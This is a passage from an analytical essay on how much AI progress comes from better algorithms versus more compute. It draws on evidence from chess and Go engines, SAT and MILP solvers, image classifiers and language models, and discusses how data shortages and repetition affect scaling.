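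If a and c are the yearly logarithmic growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and compute, algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute is a/(a + c). This is the earlier formula in doublings, written for any logarithm. For language models, Gundlach and colleagues cite yearly growth of 2.83-fold from algorithms and 4.1-fold from compute. The natural logarithms of these numbers are 1.04 and 1.41, so algorithms' share is

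1.04/(1.04 + 1.41) = 42%.

The compute used by chess programs grew by only 38% a year, which has a logarithm of 0.32. If compute for language models had grown that slowly while algorithms kept improving 2.83-fold a year, algorithms' share would be

1.04/(1.04 + 0.32) = 76%.

The second calculation assumes that slower growth in compute doesn't affect the search for better algorithms. But a might fall along with c if researchers need compute for their experiments, or rise if scarcity makes them try harder. The table shows the share in each case when compute grows by 38% a year. The fourfold gain in the last row is only an illustration.

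| Effect of slower compute growth on algorithms | Yearly gain from algorithms | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows in proportion | 27% | 42% |
| Progress continues as before | 2.83× | 76% |
| Progress speeds up | 4× | 81% |

A high algorithmic share is therefore weak evidence that scarcity led to more invention, since most of the increase in that share would happen without any extra invention. A better test is whether algorithms improved more per year where compute was scarce.

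### Scarcity as a reason to invent

Economists call the idea that scarcity encourages invention "induced innovation". When one input becomes expensive compared with the others, companies have more reason to look for methods that use less of it. A laboratory that can't buy more chips gains more from a method that halves its compute needs than from one that works only on a larger machine.

But the argument is mainly about the direction of invention, and scarcity needn't increase the total amount. Abundant compute can also encourage invention, because a method that saves 10% of compute is worth $100 million to a company that spends $1 billion on compute, but only $100,000 to one that spends $1 million.

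The usual example from AI is DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The US government began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with Nvidia's H800, a chip that complied with the export rules, and treats the models as examples of innovation under constraint.

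DeepSeek built efficient models under chip restrictions, but this doesn't show that the restrictions caused the efficiency. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have done with better chips, and laboratories with freer access to chips were also looking for ways to save compute.

DeepSeek also took many of its methods from elsewhere. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, all of them in pretraining, the main stage of learning from text. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 listed for its model, and even that count may be too high, since developers tend to cite their own organisation's work.

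*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls had reduced innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. But chip patents are weak evidence of whether AI developers find better algorithms when they have fewer chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that growing compute may have led researchers to find algorithms that work best at large scale. They had little reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than anyone had, and no way to test them. If compute stayed limited, they might instead find better ways to use small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

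Economists call this "directed technical change". It would mean that past results can't show how quickly algorithms would improve if compute were limited, because researchers would be looking for different algorithms. Barnett makes a similar point about his own data, which come from years when the leading laboratories had plenty of compute. With less compute, researchers would probably run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

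### Compute as an input to finding algorithms

Abundant compute can lead to better algorithms because researchers may need large experiments to find a method, and developers may need large training runs to benefit from it.

Experiments matter more for neural networks than for many classical algorithms. A mathematician can work out on paper that Kadane's algorithm takes about n steps. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that researchers generally can't calculate in advance how many training steps a neural network needs to reach a given level of performance, so they have to train it to find out.

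Barnett estimated how much compute this takes by adding up the operations used in the experiments each original paper reported. He also estimated the combined speed of the hardware, in trillions of operations a second.

| Improvement | Total operations | Hardware speed (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split words into fragments (2016) | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
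| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| ZeRO, a way to spread training over many processors (2020) | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention (2022) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no operations in total. Many of these were faster ways to get mathematically identical results, so checking them didn't require training a whole network. Some, such as ZeRO, still needed a lot of hardware for a short time.

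Among the other improvements, the compute used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9- to 3.4-fold. Computing speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase. Researchers also used more expensive equipment.

This growth doesn't prove that newer ideas needed more compute, because researchers with larger machines may run larger experiments. Barnett found that total operations rose with the speed of available hardware. Experiments also grew more slowly than training runs, which grew 4.1-fold a year, so they became smaller relative to the models that used their results.

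Barnett then asked how many of the improvements researchers could have developed under a strict limit on compute. About half used no more operations than the training of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and about half used hardware no faster than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. He concludes that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The limits could matter more in future. If the trends continue to 2028, the typical improvement would take about 10²⁴ operations and the equivalent of roughly 1,000 H100 chips, excluding improvements that need almost no operations.

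These estimates leave out the compute used for failed experiments, for earlier work that a method built on, and for later tests of whether the method still helped in large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. The published experiments may therefore account for only a small part of the compute used to find better algorithms.

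It is also unclear how far extra researchers could make up for a shortage of compute. The same paper mentions an attempt to measure this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute, but the results were inconclusive.

A method can take little compute to find but need much more to provide most of its benefit. The transformer's published experiments used about a 300th of the compute in a typical 2023 training run for a notable model (calculated), but most of the transformer's estimated 352-fold advantage over the LSTM appears only at that larger scale.

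Gundlach and colleagues worry that limits on compute would stop researchers from finding improvements that depend on scale at all. Such improvements may look modest in a small test, and some might even do worse than their rivals there before overtaking them in larger runs. This is possible, but the transformer isn't a good example. In their small experiments, it already needed only about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach the easier target, so a laboratory without much compute could have noticed the difference. However, they tested a modern transformer, with years of improvements that its inventors didn't have.

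SAT solvers followed a similar pattern. Programmers developed clause learning on the slow computers of the 1990s and early 2000s. In Knuth's plain implementations, clause learning solved 24 more problems than the older method on a 1999 computer and 92 more on a 2019 computer.

For methods like these, an existing invention yields larger gains as compute grows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. In this model, no algorithm can raise capability above T² if training compute stays at T, so a sudden improvement in algorithms would have only a limited effect until developers had more compute.

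### Comparing the domains

If slow compute growth gave algorithms more of the credit, Thompson and colleagues should have found that compute mattered least in chess. The table lists their estimates of yearly compute growth and the percentages of variation they attribute to compute.

| Domain | What they measured | Yearly growth | Variation explained by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Positions examined per second | 38% | 88% |
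| Weather forecasting | Speed of the computers | 51% | 73 to 94% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Speed of the computers | 70% | 85% |
| Go | Speed of the computers | 95% | 49% |
| Protein prediction | Total operations | 145% | 87% |

Chess doesn't fit the idea that algorithms get more credit where compute was scarce. Its compute grew most slowly, yet the share of its progress attributed to compute is among the highest. Compute for Go grew much faster, but Go has the lowest share.

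The protein figure can't help answer the question, because it comes from only five systems. Its standard error is larger than the estimate, so the data are consistent with no growth. Thompson and colleagues also give a growth rate of about fourfold a year for the same systems elsewhere in their paper.

The percentages in the last column are R² values, not shares of progress, but chess still doesn't fit the pattern when the gains are converted into doublings of effective compute. By that measure, algorithms account for about 13 to 26% of progress in chess and 15% in Go, although the logarithm of compute grew about twice as fast in Go.

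Slow growth in chess compute doesn't necessarily mean that compute was scarce. The cost of the computers used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and then fell. Programs were soon stronger than any human, and people preferred to run them on cheaper machines.

Spending on Go hardware jumped with both MoGo and AlphaGo, so better methods may have given programmers a reason to buy more compute. Compute and algorithmic progress would then grow together even if the methods had not depended on more compute to be developed.

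The next table compares yearly rates, which are a better test than shares. They are calculated from the gains given earlier, again assuming for chess and Go that every doubling of compute adds the same Elo.

| Domain | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP, 2001 to 2020 | 17% | 12% | 42% |
| MILP, 2001 to 2020 | 17% | 23% | 57% |
| Stockfish, 2013 to 2021 | 30% | 54% | 62% |
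| Chess, 1957 to 2019 | 38% | 5 to 12% | 13 to 26% |
| Go, from 1990 | 95% | about 13% | about 15% |
| Image classification, AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 3.1× | 2.5× | 45% |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 4.1× | 2.8× | 42% |

Algorithms have improved much faster for image classifiers and language models than for the older programs, and compute has also grown much faster. If scarcity were the main cause of invention, the table should show the opposite. If chess algorithms had improved as fast as those for language models, they would have accounted for 76% of the progress in chess.

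The pattern doesn't prove that compute produced the better algorithms, because AI also attracted a lot of money and many researchers, which would speed up progress in both. Some of the gain credited to algorithms may be due to compute, since older improvements such as the transformer save more compute at larger scales. The compute rates for LP and MILP still don't include the effect of bigger budgets.

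Stockfish comes closest to supporting the argument from scarcity, because its software improved quickly after spending on chess hardware had fallen. But slower hardware growth explains little of its high algorithmic share. If hardware had grown at its long-run rate of 38%, the share would have been 57% rather than 62%. The share is higher than in the longer chess record mostly because the measured gain in software was faster, which is partly a result of measuring that gain by the extra compute the old engine needed.

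### Slow and fast growth within image classification

Image classification is the best evidence for the arithmetic because the task stays the same while compute growth varies. Erdil and Besiroglu compared AlexNet with several later networks. The last column is calculated from the others and excludes the credit given to data.

| Compared with AlexNet | Algorithms | Compute | Data | Algorithms' share, leaving out data |
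|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none | 65% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none | 71% |
| BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% | 46% |
| ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% | 50% |

Algorithms' share is 65 to 71% for the two earlier networks, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101, but only 41 to 44% for the two later ones. The earlier two learned from the same images as AlexNet, so data couldn't get any of the credit for their progress. That may explain some of the drop, but leaving out data's credit removes only about a fifth of it. The fixed collection of images may also have had an indirect effect, by giving developers less reason to use more compute.

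The remaining drop fits the share formula, but it can't show whether scarcity encouraged invention, because Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that algorithms improved at a constant rate.

In Hernandez and Brown's results, algorithms seem to have improved faster in the early years, as the argument from scarcity predicts. GoogLeNet, from 2014, was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet, a gain of about 2.1-fold a year. From GoogLeNet to EfficientNet in 2019, efficiency rose by only about 1.6-fold a year (calculated). But three networks are very little evidence, and the pace would also have slowed if researchers found the easiest improvements to AlexNet first.

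## Does compute count for more in domains that depend on search?

Compute doesn't necessarily account for most of the progress in domains that depend on search, even though extra compute steadily improves search. Better algorithms can shrink the search, and they save more compute as the search gets larger. Algorithms have contributed at least as much as hardware to progress in SAT and MILP solvers, which rely on search.

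### Why looking ahead is expensive

The possible continuations of a chess game form a tree. Each legal move leads to a new position, which branches again with each reply. A move by one player is called a ply. If every position has W legal moves, a program that looks D plies ahead reaches W^D positions at that depth. It scores each of them and works backwards to the best move, assuming that both players always choose their best move.

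Chess positions have about 35 legal moves on average (Marsland, 1986, *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*). In a search of every move, each extra ply (one player's move) therefore multiplies the work by about 35, and a tenfold increase in compute adds only about 0.65 plies, however deep the search already is. Thompson and colleagues describe a chess algorithm that Alan Turing carried out by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes per move. A modern computer needs less than five milliseconds. That speed-up of at least 180,000-fold would add only about three and a half plies to such a search (calculated).

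Alpha-beta pruning avoids much of this work. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then evaluates a second move and finds that the opponent could reply by winning a knight. The program can reject the second move without examining the other replies, because that move is already worse than the first.

Pruning saves the most when the program examines the best moves first. In that ideal case, the number of final positions is

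W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The table gives the results for W = 35.

| Plies | All positions | With ideal pruning | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 | 18× |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 | 613× |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 | about 21,000× |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million | about 750,000× |

With alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 6 (the square root of 35) instead of 35. If this multiplier, called the effective branching factor, is b, a tenfold increase in compute adds 1/log₁₀(b) plies, which is 1.3 plies when b is 6 and 3.3 when b is 2. Better pruning therefore raises the return to compute. Pruning also becomes more valuable as computers get faster, which makes alpha-beta a scale-dependent improvement, like the transformer in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

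For example, a program with a budget of 1,225 positions can look 2 plies ahead without pruning and about 4 with it. With 1.5 million positions, it can look 4 plies ahead without pruning and about 8 with it. Of the 6 plies gained in going from 2 to 8, compute contributes 2 if it increases before the programmer adds pruning and 4 if it increases afterwards. Its Shapley share, which averages the two orders, is half, even though the program does nothing but search.

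### How far engines have cut the tree

Programs can prune more by dropping moves that merely look unpromising. In 1986 Marsland advised against most such methods because they could miss an important move, but later programmers made them work. In the TalkChess forum thread *Branching Factor of top engines*, Laskos measured the effective branching factors of several engines on small sets of test positions. The last column is calculated from his results.

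| Engine | Approximate date | Effective branching factor | Extra plies from tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty 8.11 | 1994–1995 | 4.11 | 1.6 |
| AnMon 5.10 | 1999 | 3.01 | 2.1 |
| Shredder 6 | 2002 | 2.51 | 2.5 |
| Komodo 8 | 2014 | 1.75 | 4.1 |
| Stockfish | 2014 | 1.56 | 5.2 |

Another forum member objected that an engine can easily reach a low branching factor by skipping moves, and may play worse as a result. Laskos tested this by having Komodo and AnMon play 100 games at each depth from 1 to 9 plies. From 3 plies on, the two engines were within 35 Elo of each other. But Komodo examined about 17,000 positions to search 8 plies, while AnMon examined about 830,000. When both had about a second per move, Komodo searched nearly 17 plies deep and AnMon about 9. Komodo won 99 games and drew one.

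These results allow a rough version of the two-sided test proposed in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. If branching factors stay the same in deeper searches and the engines remain equally strong at equal depth, Komodo could match AnMon with about 1/68 of the compute, while AnMon would need about 4,000 times as much to match Komodo (calculated).

Compute for chess grew by 38% a year over the long run, or about 125-fold in 15 years. Algorithms' share of the doublings would therefore be 47% by the first comparison and 63% by the second, both far above the 13 to 26% estimated for the period since 1957. The calculation relies on a few small tests, and Laskos didn't compare the engines at equal depth beyond 9 plies. But it shows that a large share for compute isn't inherent to chess.

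### What an extra ply is worth

*On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) cites an experimental estimate that each extra ply of search adds about 200 Elo to a chess program's rating, and uses it to explain why ratings rose in a nearly straight line from the 1960s to 2011. Computers became exponentially faster, but each extra ply took exponentially more work, so search depth grew steadily. At 200 Elo per ply and with ideal alpha-beta pruning, ten times as much compute would add about 260 Elo, close to the 242 that Thompson and colleagues found in their regression.

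But an extra ply adds less strength to an engine that already searches deeply. If each ply were worth 200 Elo, Stockfish's branching factor would imply that tenfold compute adds more than 1,000 Elo, while Stockfish 8 gained only 81 at the top of its measured range. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, another TalkChess thread, doubling Komodo's time added about 90 Elo from a base of 1.5 seconds per move and about 70 from a base of 15 seconds. A formula fitted to those tests predicts that doubling adds 46 Elo at a pace of 40 moves in two hours.

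In the forum thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026), one contributor claims that today's best engines gain almost nothing from doubled speed. The claim is untested and another contributor questioned it, but its direction fits the earlier measurements. More computation deepens the search by a steady number of plies, but it doesn't necessarily raise Elo at a steady rate.

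### Replacing search with training

A program that could judge every position perfectly would need to look only one move ahead. Better evaluation can therefore replace search, and a neural network can learn to evaluate positions during training. Replacing search matters especially in Go, where there are about 130,000 possible positions after each player has moved once, compared with 400 in chess.

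Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training compute trades off against inference compute. He used Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, because the board's size is easy to vary. He trained about 200 networks by self-play, using AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. In this method, the network suggests moves and evaluates positions, a tree search uses both to find stronger moves, and the network then learns from those moves.

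In Hex, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo between random and perfect play. A program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of their games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar scaling in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. The training compute needed for perfect play at Hex rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column, so even if each tenfold increase in compute adds the same Elo, perfect play at a harder game can still require more compute than is available.

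Jones then varied the size of the search during play on the 9 × 9 board. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a program could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the inference compute. This held until the search was down to a single position. He suggests that the two trade off so easily because search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to prepare the network for all the positions that could arise.

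This trade can distort estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose a developer trains a Hex program ten times longer without changing the method. A study that counts only the compute used during play would wrongly record a 15-fold algorithmic gain.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to play chess without looking ahead. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave them 15.3 billion examples. To play, the network estimates the value of every legal move and picks the move with the highest value.

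The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

They also held a tournament that included networks playing with and without search. The ratings in the table can be compared with each other but not with the Lichess ratings.

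| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Largest network from the study | 2299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | not tested | 2711 |

Search still added 478 Elo to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's approach. The new network didn't match the version of Stockfish that produced its training examples, and Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would. Size did help, since their smallest network, with a thirtieth of the parameters, was 274 Elo weaker.

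The experiment moved most of the search from play to the preparation of training data. Stockfish would have needed about 8,864 days to label the examples one at a time. The program also sometimes used Stockfish during games to avoid wasting a winning position.

Better network design can also reduce the compute needed. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a paper from the Leela project, describes transformers with features designed for chess. Ruoss and colleagues report that these features helped the transformers beat the Ruoss team's networks of similar size with less compute. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network that won all five games against a human rated above 2100 while running only once per move. That network also learned from games played using tree search.

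### Search problems in which algorithms matched hardware

Comparing linear programming with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) directly tests whether search favours compute, because MILP, unlike linear programming, requires searching through cases. With the same hardware gain for both, algorithms accounted for 42% of progress in linear programming and 57% in MILP. If search favoured compute, algorithms' share should be lower for MILP.

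Faster hardware can add little when the search method is poor. Suppose the work doubles with every variable added to a SAT problem. A computer 20 times faster can then handle only about four more variables in the same time. If a better method cuts the growth in work to 10% per variable, the same speedup allows about 31 more.

Clause learning reduces the search by removing parts of the tree. Suppose a SAT solver finds that three variable settings can't all hold at once, and adds a rule against the combination. In a problem with 100 variables, that rule excludes an eighth of all possible assignments, or 2⁹⁷ of them.

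In the contest by Fichte and colleagues, two early solvers gained little from twenty years of hardware improvements. Satz, from 1998, solved 9 problems instead of 7, and SATO, from 2000, solved 19 instead of 15. Knuth's plain programs allow a cleaner comparison between clause learning and the older method. From the results given earlier, algorithms' Shapley share of the gain between the old program on the old machine and the new program on the new machine is 63% (calculated).

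Hardware's share was closer to half in the main contest partly because both teams already used clause learning, which even Grasp, from 1996, had. The contest therefore left out much of the gain from introducing the method.

Faster hardware could also help the older method once another algorithm had simplified the problem. In the 2020 version of the study, Knuth's older program solved 4 problems on the old machine and 45 on the new one when a preprocessor simplified the formula before the search. Without the preprocessor, it solved 6 on the old machine and 4 on the new one.

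MILP solvers add constraints called cutting planes, which shrink the search tree by ruling out fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. Suppose x and y must be whole numbers and 3x + 3y can be at most 10. Then x + y can be at most 3⅓, and since it must be a whole number, at most 3. Adding the constraint x + y ≤ 3 rules out every answer with a sum of 3⅓ at once. Without it, a solver that splits the problem on x may find another fractional answer with that sum, split on y, and find yet another.

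*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* also credits better branching rules and preprocessing. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, no single technique explains the progress. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* states that linear programming can prove that a solution with 10¹⁰ variables is the best possible under more than 2^100,000 constraints, without checking them one by one.

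### From searching to predicting

In protein structure prediction, learning went further and largely replaced search. Rosetta tried many combinations of protein fragments, while AlphaFold 2 predicted the position of every amino acid directly. AlphaFold 2 could learn mainly from structures measured in laboratories, so unlike the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues, it didn't need a search program to supply the answers for training.

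Language models have moved partly toward search. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and it may try several approaches and abandon those that fail. Extra inference compute lets it explore more possibilities, much as a faster computer does for a chess program. The exchange rate that Jones found may not apply, because every finished game of Hex has a clear winner, while a language model often can't check whether its answer is right. But the accounting problem is similar, as Scher's estimates of catch-up progress showed.

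## Does it matter whether a domain can generate its own data?

Whether a domain can generate its own data mainly affects how long extra compute keeps improving results. When a field has a fixed stock of data, each increase in compute helps less than the one before. The share of progress attributed to algorithms then grows only if algorithms make better use of the data, or if researchers count better data as algorithmic progress, as many studies of language models do.

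### What happens when data runs short

The standard scaling law for language models comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

As before, L is the model's error, N is its number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text, here counted in tokens (words or word fragments). E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from a single pass through a limited amount of text.

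If D can't grow, a developer can spend extra compute only on a larger network, which shrinks the second term and leaves the third unchanged. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants from data in one of DeepMind's charts and found that the published values fitted those data poorly. A lead author of the DeepMind paper later explained that its fitting procedure had stopped too early. The re-estimated law is

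L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The table, calculated from this equation, compares a developer limited to 20 billion tokens with one who can always get more. Both start with a one-billion-parameter network, and the second developer keeps the data at 20 tokens per parameter, close to the best ratio under this law.

| Compute | Error with 20 billion tokens | Error with growing data |
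|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 10× | 2.33 | 2.29 |
| 100× | 2.24 | 2.13 |
| 1,000× | 2.21 | 2.03 |
| Unlimited | 2.17 | 1.82 |

With fixed data, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by 0.20, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.04. DeepMind's original constants give almost the same floor, 2.17. The lower rows of the table are still rough estimates, because the law comes from networks of up to about 16 billion parameters and the largest network in the table has a trillion.

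### Fixed collections, finite text and self-play

ImageNet researchers worked for years with the same training images. Protein researchers depend on structures that laboratories are slow to measure, although AlphaFold 2 also learned from its own predictions.

Text is far more plentiful, but developers need more of it as their models grow. Under DeepMind's rule, training with 100 times as much compute takes about ten times as much text. If compute grows 4.1-fold each year, the amount of text needed doubles (calculated). DeepMind projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens.

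Board games are not limited by the supply of human data, because a program can play against itself and the rules determine who won. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without learning from human games, and AlphaZero then achieved comparable results in chess and the Japanese game shogi. Developers can therefore use compute to generate new data for these programs as well as to train larger networks.

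Better algorithms still save a lot of compute when data is unlimited. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares Wu's program KataGo with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's imitation of AlphaZero. ELF trained for about 74 GPU-years, and KataGo surpassed it after about 1.4, a roughly 50-fold saving. Wu also estimated self-play compute from the number and size of the network's calculations and again found a factor of about 50, though he calls this measure crude.

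Self-play can produce any number of games, but the network has to learn to judge positions from only one noisy result per game, a win or a loss. Thorough searches give better examples of good moves but leave time for fewer games. KataGo therefore searched thoroughly on about a quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, and trained only on the thorough ones. It also learned to predict which player would own each point on the board at the end of the game, so training could correct its misjudgments of specific areas.

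Wu removed each technique in turn and measured how much longer a two-day training run would have taken to reach the same strength.

| Technique removed | Training time needed |
|---|---|
| Predicting ownership and the final score | 1.65× |
| Combining information from the whole board | 1.60× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55× |
| Mixing quick and thorough searches | 1.37× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× |
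| Forcing some exploration, then removing its bad moves from the training targets | 1.25× |

Multiplied together, these come to about 9-fold. Wu thinks this is too low because several techniques became more useful as training continued, but he also attributes some of the difference from ELF to engineering. The techniques may not help equally in other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* notes that compute may need to be divided differently for finishing more long games of Go than for searching more chess positions.

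More compute also kept helping. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), later, stronger KataGo networks were trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the version that beat ELF.

### Using the same text again

A developer who runs out of text can train on it for more than one epoch, or full pass. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that training for up to four epochs was almost as good as training on the same amount of fresh text. A model trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs had only 0.5% more error than one trained on 178 billion different tokens for one epoch.

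They describe the effective amount of data with the formula

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and R* is about 15. By this formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text and 16 epochs are worth about 10.5 (calculated). Even endless repetition is worth no more than 16. In the earlier example, repetition could make 20 billion tokens worth at most 320 billion, which would lower the floor on the error from 2.17 to about 1.95.

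*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found a tighter limit. A token's second appearance was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh token, but the average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about four to ten epochs, depending on how much training each parameter received. Of the runs that repeated data and had a suitable comparison, about a quarter did worse than a single pass over the same text. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula can't produce that result because it never gives repeats a negative value.

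With half a billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted curves reach their lowest error at 164 million parameters and about five epochs. Using more compute beyond that point makes the model worse. Their main experiments used networks of at most 361 million parameters, so the best number of epochs could differ for much larger networks.

The limit also depends on the training method. Chai and Xiong used one recipe throughout, and Muennighoff and colleagues expected that measures to stop a network from memorising its data could prevent the damage. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) trains several networks and combines them (ensembling), and reports that the error then keeps falling as compute grows. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also studies ensembles, including ways to distil one into a smaller model. Without such methods,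 the extra compute might bring no benefit, so part of the gain again depends on both compute and algorithms.

### Creating new data for language models

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks brings language models closer to self-play. A model attempts a maths problem or writes a program, software checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Extra compute then produces new training examples, some of which may be better than anything people have written.

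A game of Go always has a winner, so even programs that play at random produce a useful training signal. A language model learning from its own attempts at a problem gets no useful signal if it never solves the problem. In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge pointed out that training language models this way became practical partly because they had learned enough from existing data to succeed some of the time. Somebody also has to create the problems and ways to check the answers, whereas the rules of Go supply both the task and the check.

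Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that techniques such as reinforcement learning kept AI progress going in 2025 despite the limited supply of good text. It adds that the skills learned this way still transfer only partially, so developers may need separate tasks for many kinds of work. Companies can now improve their data by paying experts or by building exercises from existing software. Forethought expects further improvement to get harder once the data exceeds what the best humans can produce. These are arguments rather than measurements, but the limited transfer is a good reason not to expect language models to improve as freely as Go programs.

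Generated data also makes it harder to separate algorithmic progress from compute. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the larger BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. A study that counted DistilBERT's training compute but not BERT's would record an algorithmic gain of roughly 33-fold (calculated). Scher's estimates of catch-up progress have the same problem.

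### How much algorithmic progress is really data progress?

Millidge argues that better data accounts for a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress in recent language models. He says Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, mostly because its training data is larger and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks test. He also cites the revenues of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, which are about $1 billion each. He says his claim rests on experience in the field and that he could be missing something important.

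Published results seldom show whether a gain came from data or methods, because laboratories change both together. In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online comment written mostly by an AI model, a critic notes that DeepMind's Gopher needed about a tenth of the compute of two later model families to reach the same score on a common-sense test. The critic sees this as a gain made without special data, but another participant replies that Gopher trained on about 20 times as much text from books, which could also explain its lead.

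Millidge proposed a direct test, which is to train old and new designs on old and new data using the same compute. An experiment published in September 2026 did this on a small scale, with public model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the experimenters scored each model on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Data would account for about 66% of the doublings in efficiency if these gains multiplied (calculated), but they don't seem to multiply fully. The newest recipe and data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold gain that multiplying would give. Either the gains overlap or noise in the test scores distorts some of the estimates.

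The balance could be different in large models. The experiment's largest training budget was about 1,300 times smaller than that of a typical notable model in 2023 (calculated). The experimenters suggest that small models benefit unusually from carefully filtered text because they have little capacity to spare. A small experiment also can't measure the benefit of the many design changes that make very large training runs stable or affordable. The experiment left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Most of its text collections were selections from the same web archive, so the gains came from choosing better text from a finite supply.

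In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes gives a less lopsided breakdown for nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 at about a 600th of the training cost. He guesses that better data cut the cost 8-fold, better learning algorithms 5-fold, tuning for the hardware 2.5-fold and cheaper hardware 6-fold, but he didn't test these estimates.

The strongest objection to Millidge's claim comes from the work of Gundlach and colleagues. In the online discussion *most algorithmic progress is data progress linkpost*, a commenter notes that the algorithmic changes Gundlach and colleagues name explain 6,930-fold of the 22,000-fold gain estimated for 2012 to 2023, which leaves only about threefold for better data and everything else. Their total of 3,360-fold leaves a larger gap of 6.5-fold, but that is still far smaller than the algorithmic part.

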